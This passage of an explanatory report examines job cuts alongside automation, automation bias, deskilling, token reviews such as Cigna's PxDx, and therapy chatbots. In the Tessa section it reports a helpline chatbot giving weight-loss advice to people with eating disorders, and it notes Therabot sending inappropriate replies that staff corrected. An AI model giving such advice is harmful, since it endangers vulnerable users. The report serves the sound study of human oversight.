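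The Public Service Association, the union whose members would lose their jobs, called the cuts "a gamble" in *Government Cuts* (2026). It said that no country had evidence that AI could replace public servants on this scale, and cited a report in which the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, said AI should support human judgement on people's rights, not replace it. In *The push for a smaller public service* (2026), the academics Allen, Boston and Macaulay also think it far from certain that fewer jobs and more AI will give better value. These are forecasts, and the figure of 8,700 covers the whole public service, so it doesn't show how many people the welfare ministry will lose or whether those people would have checked its automated decisions.

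Worcestershire County Council in England faces a £98 million budget gap next year and plans to cut the equivalent of 100 jobs. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the council was consulting on removing 22 full-time roles in children's and adult social care, with AI taking over administrative work. Social workers would use Beam Notes, which transcribes meetings and turns them into structured reports. This might save them 20% to 30% of their time.

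At those rates, the council would need between 73 and 110 social workers using the tool to free up as many hours as 22 people work. All of that time would go to covering the lost posts, leaving no extra time for families. The union Unison calls the roles "critical to safeguarding". The council's deputy leader, Adam Kent, says AI is a way of transforming services, not removing staff, and would improve accuracy.

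Beam Notes doesn't decide who gets care. A transcript leaves out anything nobody said aloud, such as a bruise or an empty fridge, so a social worker still has to add it. She also has to read the report closely enough to notice any mistakes the tool has made.

### Measuring whether oversight has weakened

The American job losses, the growth in automated calls and the New Zealand law are on record. The New Zealand and Worcestershire cuts are plans. The claim that cuts and AI together are harming claimants is so far based on predictions and on accounts from employees, veterans and claimants' representatives.

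An agency could provide better data by publishing how many trained people examine its decisions and how many minutes they have for each, before and after the cuts, with borrowed staff counted separately. The minutes matter because staff numbers alone would not show whether a tool had freed up time for checking.

Measuring whether errors rose after the cuts requires a baseline from before them, and the VA has one for some of the decisions that hurt people most. VA OIG's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026) estimates that staff made at least one error in 9,300 (34%) of 27,100 cases closed in 2024 that concerned reducing a veteran's compensation. Inspectors could repeat the review on cases closed in 2026. A higher error rate would not prove that the cuts were responsible, but inspectors could compare offices that lost many examiners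 with offices that lost few, much as Wu and Meyer compared Indiana's counties.

An agency could also track how often staff change a tool's suggestions, but that number may fall because the tool has improved or because staff have stopped checking. To tell which, a separate team would have to rework a random sample of cases, count the tool's errors, and see how many the original examiner caught. If examiners used to catch 80 of every 100 errors and now catch 50, oversight has weakened, even if a better tool makes fewer errors overall.

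SSA could survey a sample of the people who spoke only to its automated system and count how many called again within a week. New Zealand's ministry could report how many refusals and cuts its systems make, how many a person looked at first, and how many it later reversed. Worcestershire can still collect all its baseline data, because the 22 people were still in their jobs when the consultation opened. The council could record how many hours its social workers spend with families now, and again a year after the posts are cut.

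## Why the remaining reviewers miss errors

Investigators let through thousands of Michigan's false fraud findings, so human review doesn't guarantee that mistakes will be caught. The problem is much older than automated welfare. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a job leaves people with its hardest parts and takes away the practice they need to do them.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. The operator also tends to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so he needs to be more skilled than average when he is out of practice.

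Experiments have found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task", because the operator has no good basis for judging those decisions.

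Bainbridge thought people could solve problems impressively well when they weren't under time pressure. A benefit claim, unlike a chemical reaction, can wait while someone reads the file, so a welfare office should suit human oversight better than a control room, provided it gives reviewers the time. But reviewers still need practice, and if software handles all the simple claims, new staff may never learn what an ordinary claim looks like. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have the same skills.

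### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a caseworker to refuse a valid claim because the software recommended refusal, or to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

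| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 were wrong. A real product might be wrong much less often, so the table doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals. But a more reliable product may be no easier to oversee. Bainbridge expected operators to monitor a machine less effectively after it had worked well for a long time.

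Clinicians diagnosing autism in children also have trouble catching software's errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, they were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it didn't, and their confidence did not depend on whether the software was right. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a large language model's wrong advice swayed physicians, and warns psychologists about the same risk.

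*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. When the AI showed them a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. A control group that saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on those questions. Expertise helped, as it did with the mammograms, but not nearly enough to make the tutors a reliable check.

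Reviewers may miss fewer errors if they make up their own minds before they see the machine's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that this worked in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Warnings may help too, according to *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which describes three experiments with an invented medical task. But a caseworker who decides every case before looking at the recommendation has already done most of the job, so the agency saves little of her time.

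One way to help reviewers catch errors is to have the software check decisions after a caseworker makes them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which a caseworker makes a preliminary decision on a food stamp application, and a language model then reads the file and points out possible mistakes. The simulation assumes that staff who review a real error will correct it 80% of the time. Nobody has measured that figure in practice, though checking one specific mistake should be easier than finding fault with a finished decision. Staff would still have no reason to look for errors that both the caseworker and the model had missed.

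### Time per case

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents seen by the news organisation ProPublica. A system called PxDx compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses that Cigna thought justified it, and picked out the claims that didn't match. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

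Reviewing 300,000 refusals takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Alan Muney, whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. He was certain that the system had saved billions of dollars.

Before PxDx, a refusal usually went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay a small bill than to question it. This protected patients with small claims until refusals became cheap and Cigna could make many more of them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about US$2.4 million.

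Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple matching software, not AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of its claims, come after the patient has had the treatment and usually cost the patient nothing. It told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors refused claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. If Cigna's description is right, PxDx did less harm than a system that blocks treatment. But a doctor can't exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so these were token reviews.

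### Missing information

More time alone would not have made the Cigna reviews useful. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors using PxDx did not see patients' records.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a US$350 blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. One company document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

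A benefits caseworker could miss an error in a similar way. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical failure of Avola, software that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible. A check against official records fails, and Avola wrongly recommends a refusal. The caseworker has the final say but trusts the software because it seems merely to apply the law. Avola may have applied the law correctly but to the wrong facts, so a caseworker who checks only its reasoning would find nothing wrong.

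Explaining how software reached its answer, a popular remedy, can make its errors harder to catch. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and another in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors. If a database contains the wrong wage, the explanation will probably repeat it. To find the error, a reviewer needs other evidence, such as a payslip or a call to the employer.

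### Penalties for disagreeing

A reviewer who finds an error may still hesitate to act on it. In *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), a design study with social service practitioners, one worker worried about leaving a record of disagreeing with the tool. It would eventually be clear what the tool had recommended, the worker said, "but then you went and did something else".

Production targets can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with a recommendation even when no one threatens them. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. If an examiner can agree with a recommendation in five minutes but needs an hour to gather evidence against it and write up the reasons, each disagreement takes as long as 12 agreements.

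Agreeing with the machine can also get staff into trouble. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, both the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. But according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks frontline staff often become scapegoats for choices made by their leaders and by technology companies.

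There is less evidence that penalties weaken oversight than there is for automation bias. The evidence on penalties shows that staff worry about blame and that some employers reward speed, but not how many errors get through as a result.

### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of a worker's ability to do a task after a machine takes it over. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it only on some days.

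*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

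However, the two periods involved different patients, and the later group was slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but other differences may remain. The clinics also got much busier. They did 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, with and without AI combined, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might have spent less time looking. The study has no data on how long they took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do much of the searching, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap.

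Even with the AI on, the detection rate was only 25.3%, lower than before the clinics had it, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had only lost some of their unaided skill, the AI might have made up for the loss, so the patients or the workload may have changed as well. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues make this point when they argue that the doctors' abilities were unlikely to have drifted for unrelated reasons. They suggest that people who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may have been paying less attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

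A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in doctors' skill over three years of colonoscopies at one hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept their higher detection rates without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, the researchers write that studies of deskilling differ too much in their methods and patients to settle the question.

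AI can still improve results overall. Calafiore (2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals. Doctors using AI found significantly more adenomas, whatever their skill level. Deskilling matters most when the software fails or when a person has to judge whether it is right.

The greater risk may be to people who learn the job with the machine already in place. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI in colonoscopy. Those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert, while most late-career doctors had stopped using the AI. Some practitioners in *Empowering Social Service with AI* worried that junior colleagues might not recognise poor advice from AI. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study,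 told Scientific American there was no established solution to deskilling. An agency that lays off its experienced examiners loses their skills at once, whether or not AI erodes the skills of those who stay.

### The call screeners who overrode wrong scores

Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than most of this evidence would suggest. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home or be the subject of another report. A technical fault then made some scores wrong by feeding the model incorrect information, including zeros for families that had a relevant history.

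De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that the screeners were right, since more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

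Screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The county marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one without investigating. Screeners investigated 66% of all marked cases and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they dismissed many false alarms despite the extra step. The study found no clear sign that they corrected overestimates when the displayed score was below the top range. False alarms cause much of the harm in welfare fraud work, so these results are less reassuring there.

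The screeners may not have realised that any score was wrong. A screener who read the file, formed her own view and gave the score only some weight would have produced much the same pattern. Many of the errors were also small. But the study observed trained staff making real decisions about children, so it is more relevant to casework than an experiment with invented cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners had heard the allegation themselves, and they had time to look up the family's history in the county's records, where the information was still correct. The Cigna doctors had neither the time nor the patient's file.

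Allegheny's screeners also had the authority to reach a different decision. They could close even cases marked for mandatory investigation if a supervisor agreed. Australia's aged-care assessors meet the person and may know that a funding level is wrong, but they can't change it.

Finally, the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not know whether people hired later would do as well. If they don't, ordinary staff turnover could weaken the county's human check even without job cuts. Training new screeners on cases without a score might prevent this. Bainbridge similarly suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short period in every shift.

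### Green's case for testing oversight first

Governments mostly write rules as if any reviewer could do what the Allegheny screeners did. Of the 41 policies in Green's survey, 14 rely on human discretion, meaning a person can overrule the algorithm. Among the surveyed policies that restrict fully automated decisions, 12 let people request human intervention afterwards, which helps only those who know about this right and can use it in time.

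Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but argues that most research contradicts it. People accept bad advice from algorithms and also reject good advice. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as they should have. American judges, by contrast, often overrule risk scores, frequently to jail defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

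Green also argues that human oversight gives false reassurance. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score has no purpose if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, a judge's ability to ignore it isn't enough of a safeguard. Officials with doubts about a tool may approve it anyway because they expect someone else to catch its mistakes.

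Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and show that it is accurate and fair. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need evidence that they could do the job. Researchers would test the arrangement first with ordinary volunteers and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

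This would be slow, and a small agency might struggle to pay for the experiments. Green may also be too pessimistic about some kinds of welfare work. Many of the studies he cites concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check when making the decision. But a reviewer can often find out whether someone worked in March by reading payroll records, as staff did in HMRC's pilot.

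Whether reviewers can do this in a particular office depends on who they are and how much time they have. If an agency tests its system with ten experienced examiners and then lays off three, the result is now weak evidence about the seven who remain. Green's proposal would protect against such cost-saving cuts only if the agency repeated the test whenever it reduced the number of reviewers or their time per case.

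## Chatbots in place of helpline staff and therapists

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, closed its human-staffed helpline and promoted a chatbot called Tessa. Researchers had tested a different version of Tessa on people who were less ill, and had read its conversations during the test.

### The closing of the helpline

NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. The helpline had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and, by NEDA's count, 90 to 165 volunteers at any time. The paid staff trained and oversaw the volunteers, as Wells reports in *Can a chatbot help people with eating disorders*. Many of the volunteers had recovered from eating disorders.

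During the pandemic the number of contacts more than doubled, and more of them came from people who were suicidal, harming themselves or suffering abuse. Katy Meta, a 20-year-old student who volunteered from her college room, exchanged messages with a suicidal girl who said she was 11. The girl had just told her parents about her eating disorder, and they said they didn't believe in eating disorders.

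Staff burned out and many left. The rest voted to form a union and formally notified NEDA of the result on 27 March 2023. Four days later the chair of the board, Geoff Craddock, told them on a video call that they would lose their jobs and that NEDA was winding down the helpline, "with a transition to Tessa" expected around 1 June.

NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with it. Its managers said that volunteers without crisis training were handling emergencies, and that NEDA now had a legal duty to report self-harm and child abuse, which had raised its insurance premiums. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. Lauren Smolar, a vice president, wanted people in crisis to use 988, the national crisis line, which is staffed by trained counsellors. These are serious reasons, and a suicidal child probably should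 not have had to rely on a student volunteer.

The staff did not believe them. Abbie Harper, a helpline worker quoted in *National Eating Disorder Association replaces human helpline staff with an AI chatbot* (Morris, 2023), wrote, "This is about union busting, plain and simple." The timing makes her suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. NEDA probably needed more than four days to plan the closure, though it may have known about the union before the formal notice. Neither side said the main aim was to save money.

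Accounts differ on whether Tessa was a replacement for the helpline. NEDA told Cheddar News that it had never meant the chatbot to replace treatment, and in June its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said people had confused two separate decisions. But her email to volunteers on 31 March had announced both together, saying that NEDA would "begin to pivot to the expanded use of AI-assisted technology". Tessa had been on NEDA's website alongside the helpline since February 2022, and it became a replacement when NEDA closed the helpline, whatever its designers had intended.

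### Advice on losing weight

In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa soon began giving weight-loss advice. It recommended a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). It also suggested buying skin calipers to measure body composition, CBS News reports in *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. Maxwell pointed out that such advice may sound harmless to most people but can feed an eating disorder.

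By Maxwell's account, NEDA officials said on social media that her claims were a lie, and deleted the post when she sent them screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, then got Tessa to produce similar answers, as Morris (2023) describes in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. NEDA disabled Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots. The helpline had already stopped taking new calls and messages, so people looking for help could use neither it nor Tessa.

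### How a scripted chatbot came to write its own answers

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University, led the team that built Tessa with NEDA funding. Tessa was a rule-based chatbot, which can only choose from replies people have written in advance. Shortly before Maxwell's conversation, Fitzsimmons-Craft had told reporters that Tessa couldn't "go off the rails", which fairly described the version she had tested.

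Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, the company that ran Tessa, told Michigan Public that a systems upgrade in 2022 had added an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, which composes new text. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. NEDA also told Cheddar News that someone had hacked the chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with Rauws's explanation.

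*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that when a user asked the scripted version of Tessa something the script didn't cover, it apologised for not having an answer and steered the user back to the prepared material. This was irritating, and one user told Tessa to get in touch when it had a brain, but it also kept Tessa from giving advice that nobody had written. The upgrade was dangerous partly because its question-answering feature removed that protection. Maxwell began with a question, so she probably went straight to the feature the researchers had never tested.

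The script also had failures. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user wrote "Don't eat", and the scripted reply praised the user's hard work. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders organisation, showed NEDA a conversation in which Tessa urged her to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps. Rauws said those lines came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written them. If the vendor and the designers couldn't agree on what the script contained, NEDA could not easily check that Tessa was following it.

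*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because even the version in the study used an algorithm to classify messages as positive or negative. That is correct, but the algorithm only affected which prepared reply a user received. The 2022 upgrade allowed replies that no clinician had seen.

### Why the trial did not cover helpline callers

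The scripted Tessa had good evidence behind it. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* mentions a 2021 paper that followed more than 700 volunteers. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health* reports that Tessa took them through eight conversations of about ten minutes each and reduced worries about weight and shape among American women at risk of an eating disorder, whose average age was 21. The benefit over a control group remained after six months.

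Those women were at risk, while many helpline callers were already ill. When Chan and colleagues screened participants for Tessa, they excluded anyone who appeared to have an eating disorder and told them how to reach the helpline that NEDA later closed.

The trial also compared Tessa with a waiting list, so it could show that the programme was better than nothing, but not that it was as good as talking to a volunteer. It measured worries about weight, which would not show whether a caller had found treatment.

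Over six months of Tessa's development, seven of the researchers reviewed 52,129 comments from 2,409 users, along with Tessa's replies. This took them at most 60 hours in total, or about ten hours a month. They advised continuing the reviews after the programme was finished, because later changes could introduce new faults. A monthly review would probably have caught diet advice that wasn't in the script, and it would have cost much less than the helpline's payroll.

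Reviewers can find bad replies this way, but they can't rescue a person in danger, because they may read the conversation up to a month later. They read more than 2,000 lines an hour.

Tessa was based on Student Bodies, an older online programme with human moderators. An earlier study had found that people did better with some human guidance than with none. But moderators cost too much for a programme meant for large numbers of people, so Chan and colleagues built a chatbot. They accepted a weaker programme to reach more people, which makes sense for prevention but is a poor reason to replace a helpline.

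### What staff did in the Therabot trial

Nicholas Jacobson, a researcher on the Tessa paper, also leads the Dartmouth College team behind Therabot, a chatbot that generates its own replies. In March 2025 the team published the first randomised trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025). They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and some were in more than one group.

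The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes a trial in which researchers gave 106 people Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts for four weeks, then had four weeks to use it without prompts. The PHQ-9 is a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and a fall of 5 points is enough to matter to a patient.

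| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, and the effects at four weeks were large. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms among Therabot users, but people on the waiting list had also improved about half as much by eight weeks.

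Everyone knew who had the chatbot, which may have influenced how participants rated their own symptoms. About 27% were also receiving medication or therapy. The sample was well educated and may have been unusually open to AI. Still, a difference of more than 3 points is promising.

Therabot looked for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, and when it found them it showed a button for calling the emergency services or a crisis line. Trained staff also checked every reply after it was sent. They contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, and stepped in another 15 times because of concerns about someone's safety. They could correct bad advice but couldn't stop a participant from seeing it. A Vermont law signed in June 2026 requires a licensed professional to review such advice before the user sees it.

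Fifteen safety interventions among 106 people in eight weeks is a high rate. At that rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 14,000 over the same period, or 250 a day. The service's rate might be lower, since the trial deliberately recruited people with serious symptoms, but a service that sells therapy will attract such people too.

The trial tested Therabot while staff monitored it. Most of the improvement in symptoms probably came from the chatbot, because staff intervened only 28 times while participants sent an average of 260 messages each. That benefit might remain without the staff, but nobody knows what would have happened to the participants in those 15 cases if no one had contacted them. A company that drops the staff to save money can cite the trial's symptom scores, but the trial doesn't show that the company's users will be safe.

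Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". In August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved studies, according to Valley News (2026). Heinz's team ends each study with a formal hand-off, partly because some users are sorry to lose the chatbot. But anyone can download an app marketed as an AI therapist, and two unrelated products have used the name Therabot.

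### The trials that followed

Two later studies, of chatbots called Ash and Kai, also had people standing by.

| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Main result | Human safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 299 adults with at least moderate symptoms | Nobody | Large average improvement within 10 weeks, though 57% did not respond | Clinicians checked that automatic safeguards escalated cases properly |
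| Kai | 995 students with mild to moderate distress | Group therapy and a waiting list | Anxiety fell about 2 points more than in either comparison group | Support team on call day and night |

In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed users of Ash, a product of Slingshot AI, which employs some of the researchers. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how much of the users' improvement would have happened anyway. In the Therabot trial, a substantial share of the improvement would have.

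The Kai trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, ran for 12 weeks in Israel in 2025, with a three-month follow-up. It is more useful for judging whether a chatbot can replace human staff because it included face-to-face group therapy. Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy did and 2.15 points more than the waiting list, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. Group therapy therefore did no more for anxiety than waiting did, so the result doesn't show that Kai could match a human service that reduces anxiety effectively.

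The researchers stress that Kai is not a substitute for human treatment, especially for complex conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder, according to a news release on EurekAlert!. When the system detects acute distress, it alerts the support team so someone can intervene.

Researchers have monitored participants even in studies that seemed to pose little danger. *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026) tested online activities for stress and didn't ask about suicide. The researchers still reviewed what people wrote every day and had a plan for anyone at risk, though they never had to use it.

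The benefits look smaller across many trials than in the Therabot trial. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The review found an average effect on depression of about a fifth of a standard deviation. That would be a little over one point on the PHQ-9 if scores varied as much as the changes in score did in the Therabot trial. Under a stricter statistical test, the result was compatible with no effect. Anxiety did not improve significantly. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months.

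Another analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a larger effect on depression (0.40 standard deviations across ten studies) and again no effect on anxiety. In a year-long trial, a generative chatbot did not reduce depression or anxiety among new and expectant mothers, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*.

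Much less is known about harm. The 20 trials reported very little about safety. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), a review of 119 papers published in August 2026 listed 22 kinds of harm that chatbots might do to mental health, but could not establish how often the main ones occur. Trials with staff on hand may understate the harm, because staff can step in before it gets worse.

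### Getting from a message to help

For escalation to work, the system has to detect that someone is in danger and alert a human who is available and able to act. If each of these four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66% of the people in danger get help.

**Detecting the risk.** Keywords triggered the scripted Tessa's crisis module nine times during the study by Chan and colleagues. One user had written about "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning negative talk about bodies. The module asked about suicide, and the conversation kept repeating itself until the user gave up. Yet Tessa congratulated users who had felt best about their bodies when they were underweight. Language models understand context much better, but *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes substantial gaps in their safety in conversations with many turns.

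Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, 50 of whom are in danger, and its software alerts staff when a user seems to be at risk. If the software flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, staff receive 239 alerts, of which only 40 are real. A company can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but it will then miss more people in danger.

Some systems alert only the user. Therabot's crisis button did nothing until the participant pressed it, so the button alone did not count as escalation. Showing a phone number costs a company almost nothing, but a distressed person still has to make the call. Kai's system, by contrast, contacts the support team.

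Dartmouth reported that Therabot's use sometimes rose in the middle of the night, so a team that works office hours would miss some of the people who need it. An alert to NEDA's overstretched helpline might have gone unanswered for days. A chatbot can refer people to 988 instead, which may be the right choice, but the company then relies on staff that someone else pays for.

Whoever receives an alert about a user needs training and a way to reach that user. Therabot's users had enrolled in a study, so staff could contact them. Some of Tessa's users were anonymous, so nobody could have phoned them or sent help. NEDA's volunteers could talk to a suicidal caller but, by NEDA's account, weren't trained to handle the emergency.

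A company that cuts its support team weakens only the last two steps. The software still detects risk and sends alerts, so a manager who tracks only the number of alerts will see no change.

### Users with no therapist to lose

The best argument for therapy chatbots is that many of their users would otherwise get no treatment, so a chatbot can be worth having even if it is not as good as a therapist. Jacobson estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. In a 2025 survey by the American Psychological Association, nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients, and more than a third took no insurance, according to Valley News. Almost three-quarters of the people who used Therabot in the trial were receiving no other treatment.

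Trials with people on a waiting list provide evidence about chatbots that add to a service. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) studied a scripted chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment, who kept their place in the queue while they used it. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another scripted chatbot, which offers education about body image and eating disorders in both countries. Staff from Canada's National Eating Disorder Information Centre helped with the evaluation.

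The argument is much weaker when a chatbot replaces people. The nearly 70,000 users of NEDA's helpline already had someone to contact, so the fair comparison was between Tessa and the helpline, and nobody had tested that. NEDA could answer that the helpline was failing many of its users. A chatbot might well have helped the 46% who couldn't get an immediate response, but the other 54% lost the immediate response they had been getting.

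The shortage of therapists also makes it more important that chatbots can pass users to a human. Dominic Candido, a psychologist in New Hampshire, asks patients to tell him if they use chatbots, in case the advice conflicts with their treatment. People without a therapist have nobody to notice when a chatbot's advice is making things worse, and may be able to reach a human only through the chatbot.

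A health service that says it is adding a chatbot without replacing staff could show this by reporting whether staff hours fall afterwards. It would have to keep reporting, because it could still replace staff with the chatbot in a later budget. The shortage of therapists is partly due to a lack of money, and a funder who thinks a chatbot is good enough may pay for fewer therapists.

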